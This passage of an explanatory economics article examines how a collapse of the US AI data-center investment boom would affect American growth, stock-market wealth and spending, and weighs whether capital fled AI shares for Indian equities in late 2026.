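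If the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, the effects in the model would roughly reverse, but faster than they built up. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year would instead grow by about 1.5% and then 1.75%, which Furman describes as "nothing resembling a recession".

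He also says this is one model, not the definitive truth. Its main weakness here is that it treats a bust as a boom in reverse. A bust can bankrupt companies, and lenders' losses on data centers could make them more cautious with other borrowers. After the dotcom crash, the United States had a mild recession in 2001, and unemployment rose from about 4% to about 6% over the next two years. Half a point is a reasonable central estimate, but the damage is more likely to be larger than smaller.

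A fall could also do more damage the larger AI investment becomes. The next table shows the direct loss if AI investment suddenly halved, assuming 75% of it is still spent on imports.

| AI investment before the fall | Lost investment | Lost US production |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of GDP, roughly the 2026 level | 1.25% of GDP | 0.3% of GDP |
| 3.6%, the level analysts expect in 2027 | 1.8% | 0.45% |
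| 4.6%, the level in 2032 on a steady path to $10.3 trillion | 2.3% | 0.6% |

If American factories start making more of the chips, the boom will add more to US output, and a slump will subtract more.

### Would the US be in recession without data centers?

Van Nieuwerburgh has described the boom as far more important. "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he told Columbia Business School. According to the school's article, AI infrastructure was driving nearly all observed US growth by late 2025.

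Claims like this usually count imported equipment as if it added to US output. Carpinelli and colleagues cite a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI capex added 1.1 percentage points to growth earlier in 2025. The economy grew at an annual rate of only 1.4% in the last quarter of that year, so subtracting 1.1 points would leave 0.3%. But if three-quarters of the spending went on imports, American production contributed only about 0.3 points, and subtracting that would leave growth of 1.1%.

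Furman's simulation also accounts for economic activity that would have replaced the boom. Without the boom, interest rates would have been lower and builders might have put up more houses. Simply subtracting data centers from GDP leaves out any such replacement.

Furman calculated in 2025 that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in US demand in the first half of that year. This is compatible with his new estimate, because US demand includes demand for servers imported from Mexico. His 0.6% is the total effect on GDP since mid-2024, which comes to less than 0.3 percentage points a year over those nine quarters. The economy was growing by a little over 2% a year during that period.

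*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a set of notes from the Economic Policy Institute in Washington, also rejects the claim that AI was keeping the US out of recession. It estimates that AI-related investment added about 0.35 percentage points more than usual to growth in the first half of 2025, before subtracting imports. But it warns that the claim could become true if the rest of the economy weakened.

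There are signs of that weakness. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction of commercial and industrial buildings other than data centers and power projects fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell by 22%.

How worrying this is depends on the cause. If AI companies pushed up interest rates and hired away electricians, a fall in AI spending would help other builders recover. EPI instead blames tariffs, deportations, policy uncertainty and government borrowing, which puts upward pressure on interest rates. An AI slump wouldn't fix most of those problems, so other construction would replace less of the lost spending. Both explanations are probably partly right.

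### How doubts about revenue would spread

The fund warns that doubts about AI revenue would spread to related industries, then affect US shares and growth, and finally affect which countries investors choose. The effect of share prices on growth is the easiest of these to estimate.

EPI uses a standard rule that people spend about two cents less a year for every dollar they lose in the stock market. In its example, the price-earnings ratio (share prices divided by companies' yearly profits) falls from 40 to 30 while profits stay the same. American households would then lose about $10 trillion of their $40 trillion in shares and cut their spending by $200 billion a year.

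| Loss in share values | Cut in yearly spending | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $2.3 trillion, the Nasdaq-100's loss on 5 November 2026 | $46 billion | 0.15% |
| $10 trillion, EPI's example | $200 billion | 0.65% |
| $14 trillion, the top of Hepp's range for a loss of confidence in AI | $280 billion | 0.9% |

The first and last rows are upper limits, because foreigners own some of the shares and their losses wouldn't reduce spending in American shops. The losses would also have to last, since few people cut their spending because of one bad day in the market.

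EPI finds this less worrying than the crash of 2008. Relative to the economy, a $10 trillion loss would be about half as large as the housing and stock market losses in that crash. Much of the earlier loss was in housing, and people cut their spending two or three times as much when their homes lose value as when their stocks do.

If shares lost $10 trillion and AI investment halved, the direct effects would reduce GDP by about 1%. This is more than Furman's estimate, partly because his simulation includes the Fed's response. EPI thinks a rapid loss of close to 1% could be near the threshold for a recession.

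How bad an AI slump becomes may therefore depend on the Fed. With inflation at 3.7% in September, it might hesitate to cut interest rates, but it could stop raising them. In early December, investors were still almost certain that the Fed would raise rates that month. After a weak jobs report, however, they expected two further increases in 2027 instead of three, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

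Falling share prices could also reduce AI investment directly, because some hyperscalers now sell new shares to help pay for it. Rastogi reports that Alphabet raised about $62 billion this way in the first nine months of 2026 and that Meta is selling up to $97.5 billion. If Alphabet's share price had been 20% lower, the same number of new shares would have raised about $50 billion.

But the companies can't stop spending overnight. Rastogi adds up the debts, purchase commitments and leases not yet started of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and gets about $3.1 trillion, or 4.6 years of their operating cash flow. These commitments would slow a slump, since chipmakers and builders would keep receiving payments for work already under contract. They would also leave the companies with less money for anything new.

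Existing data centers would continue to add to GDP. When someone in the United States buys a ChatGPT subscription, or a foreign company rents an American server, the sale counts as US output. Carpinelli and colleagues expect new data centers to earn about as much in yearly revenue as the original investment, because a rack that costs $4.5 million to install rents for at least $6.6 million a year.

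That seems much too optimistic. At that price, the 1,170 racks in one of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses would bring in $7.7 billion a year, five times what the campus needs to pay for itself. The calculation uses the published rent and assumes that the racks are always busy, but large customers negotiate discounts. These sales would also provide the least protection in the fund's scenario, where disappointing AI revenue starts the slump.

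### The fall in chip shares

On 5 November, the main index of US chip shares fell 12.25%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). It was the index's worst day since March 2020 and left it more than a third below its June peak. The Nasdaq-100, a technology-dominated index of large companies, lost $2.3 trillion in value, according to Ehsan's *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* (2026).

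Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) attributes the selloff to investors' fear that Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, would restrict data center construction, rather than to disappointing revenue. Still, the losses spread as the fund described. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, ended the day lower.

The fund may have been describing this fall rather than predicting it. The IANS story came out four days later and mentions how oil prices reacted to the elections, so the fund was still working on the commentary that week.

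Shares have swung sharply since then, as the S&P 500's closing levels show.

| Date | S&P 500 | Change that day | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 7,689 | | |
| 5 November | 7,354 | -4.4% | Fear of limits on data centers |
| 19 November | 7,176 | -2.0% | Worries that the AI boom may be over |
| 27 November | 7,298 | +1.6% | Investors buy AI shares after the fall |
| 4 December | 7,297 | -1.5% | OpenAI's revenue shortfall and problems at Nvidia |

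By 13 November, the index had recovered about three-fifths of its 5 November loss, but it then fell again. On 19 November it fell for the sixth time in a row, and more than 90% of its companies declined, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Yet Anthropic's shares had a strong first day of trading that day, so investors hadn't given up on AI companies altogether.

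The following week was Wall Street's best in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008 (Reuters, 2026, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*). Some of the swings had little to do with AI demand. In late November, chip shares soared after a chief executive got their job back, then lost most of the gain the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*).

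The market's fall on 4 December is a better test of the fund's warning because it followed reports that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below target. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the chip index fell 6.4%, one day after passing 10,000. AMD lost 8.02% and Broadcom 7.82%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

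So doubts about one AI developer's revenue did spread to its suppliers, but not much further, since five of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose that day. Nvidia's own troubles make the evidence less clear. Senators had questioned its chief executive about suspected diversion of its chips, and the company was expected to miss the deadline for its quarterly report.

US growth shows little sign yet of having suffered. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November after gaining 144,000 in October, but an economist at ING Bank said the only encouraging parts of the jobs report were construction and manufacturing, two of the industries where a fall in data center building should appear first. The S&P 500 was still 6.6% higher on 4 December than at the start of the year, so shareholders had gained over the year, though less than they expected in October.

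### Has money moved from AI to India?

The fund's argument about India starts from October's share prices, which IANS reported.

| Market | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| India (Sensex) | +2.7% |
| India (Nifty) | +1.9% |
| Taiwan | -5.7% |
| Emerging markets (MSCI index) | -6.6% |
| South Korea | -16.2% |

South Korea and Taiwan make many of the chips and servers that American companies import, so they would lose much of that production in an AI slump. India supplies much less of this equipment. Investors therefore treat Indian shares as a way to invest in a growing economy without betting on AI.

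But foreign money didn't lift Indian shares in October. Foreign investors sold a net 348 billion rupees of them that month, after selling 359 billion in September, according to IANS's *FPIs return to Dalal Street, invest Rs 53,739 crore in November* (2026). Indian investors must have been buying. Foreigners also withdrew nearly $45 billion from South Korea and Taiwan in October, but on balance none of that money went into Indian shares. So October, which the fund used to support its argument, is evidence that India's market can hold up when AI shares fall, but not that capital moves there.

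November fits the fund's argument much better. Foreign investors bought a record 1.56 trillion rupees (roughly $17 billion) of Indian shares, according to IANS's *FPI inflows into Indian equities turn positive for 1st time in FY27* (2026). By 20 November, they had been net buyers for 14 trading days in a row while AI shares fell.

That story's headline says foreigners had bought more Indian shares than they sold since the financial year began in April. This can't be right if, as the story also says, November's purchases returned only 53% of what they had withdrawn earlier in the year. The monthly figures are safer to use.

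The fund expects India to benefit, and Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, has also raised that possibility. On 2 October, he said that a fall in AI valuations in advanced countries "may have a positive impact in terms of capital inflows". But Dey (2026), in *AI investment boom supports markets, but slowdown could trigger sharp repricing*, reports that he also listed stretched AI valuations among five major risks to the global financial system.

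The investment bank Jefferies was more enthusiastic. It saw India as a potential winner from the move out of AI, according to Business Today's *AI trade losing momentum?* (2026). It pointed to foreign buying that had already resumed, so it was partly describing recent events.

SBI Mutual Fund manages Indian assets and Jefferies earns money when investors trade, so both have a commercial interest in this argument. Malhotra doesn't sell investments, so his support is the most useful of the three, though he said only that inflows might rise.

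Several other things attracted foreign investors in November. IANS's *FIIs pump record Rs 1.01 lakh crore into Indian equities in November* (2026) lists strong company profits and cheaper oil, which helps India because it imports most of what it uses. US 10-year and 30-year yields had also fallen by a third of a percentage point from their October highs, making American bonds less attractive. Free Press Journal's *FPI Inflows Surge To ₹76,189 Crore In November* (2026) adds lower valuations for large Indian companies and reports of possible tax relief. These happened at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the $17 billion came because of AI.

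The buying has already slowed. Foreigners' purchases averaged 65 billion rupees a day in the third week of November and 44 billion in the fourth, according to IANS's *FII inflows in Indian markets reach Rs 1,29,579 crore in November* (2026). They bought 127 billion over the first four trading days of December, according to Free Press Journal's *FPIs Pump ₹12,733 Crore Into Indian Equities In December* (2026). About 101 billion of that came on 1 December, which leaves less than 9 billion a day for the other three.

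### Would India gain from a larger crash?

The fund wrote that any weakening of the AI trade "should mean capital moving to other areas". This is true of an individual investor, who can sell Nvidia shares and buy shares in an Indian bank, but somebody else has to buy the Nvidia shares. When the Nasdaq-100 lost $2.3 trillion in a day, most of that value disappeared as prices fell and didn't become cash that investors could invest in India.

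India gains if investors change where they put new savings, or if they sell AI shares at lower prices to buy Indian ones. They are most likely to do this when they have lost enthusiasm for AI but are still willing to take risks. This was mostly the case in November. Even after falling to about 7,000 late in the month, the S&P 500 was only about 10% below its record.

In a panic, investors often sell shares of every kind and move into cash or US government bonds. Some have to sell whatever they can to repay loans or return money to their customers. Investors who leave an emerging markets index fund also sell its Indian shares, even if they have no concerns about India. Few major markets besides India's rose in October, so the selling had already spread well beyond AI companies.

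Earlier crashes were bad for Indian shares. The Sensex lost about half its value in 2008, although the crisis began with American mortgages. It also lost more than half between February 2000 and September 2001, as the dotcom boom collapsed. The dotcom case is an imperfect guide, because India had its own boom in technology shares and a stock market scandal. Still, it shows that a technology bust in the United States doesn't automatically help India.

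Indian investors can soften the effect of foreign selling, as they did in October, but they can also limit the gains from foreign buying. From November 1 to 27, Indian institutions such as mutual funds and insurers sold a net 555 billion rupees of shares, more than two-fifths of what foreigners bought on the same measure. The Nifty fell 0.75% in the last full week of the month despite the record foreign inflow.

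Higher share prices also wouldn't protect India's exporters from a serious US slowdown. The fund noted that India's goods exports rose about 23% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by a recovery in global trade and better tariff terms. A slowdown would threaten that growth. India could well attract more money if AI shares decline gradually and the US economy keeps growing. But if AI spending collapses and causes a recession, foreign investors would probably sell Indian shares at first and might return once prices had fallen.
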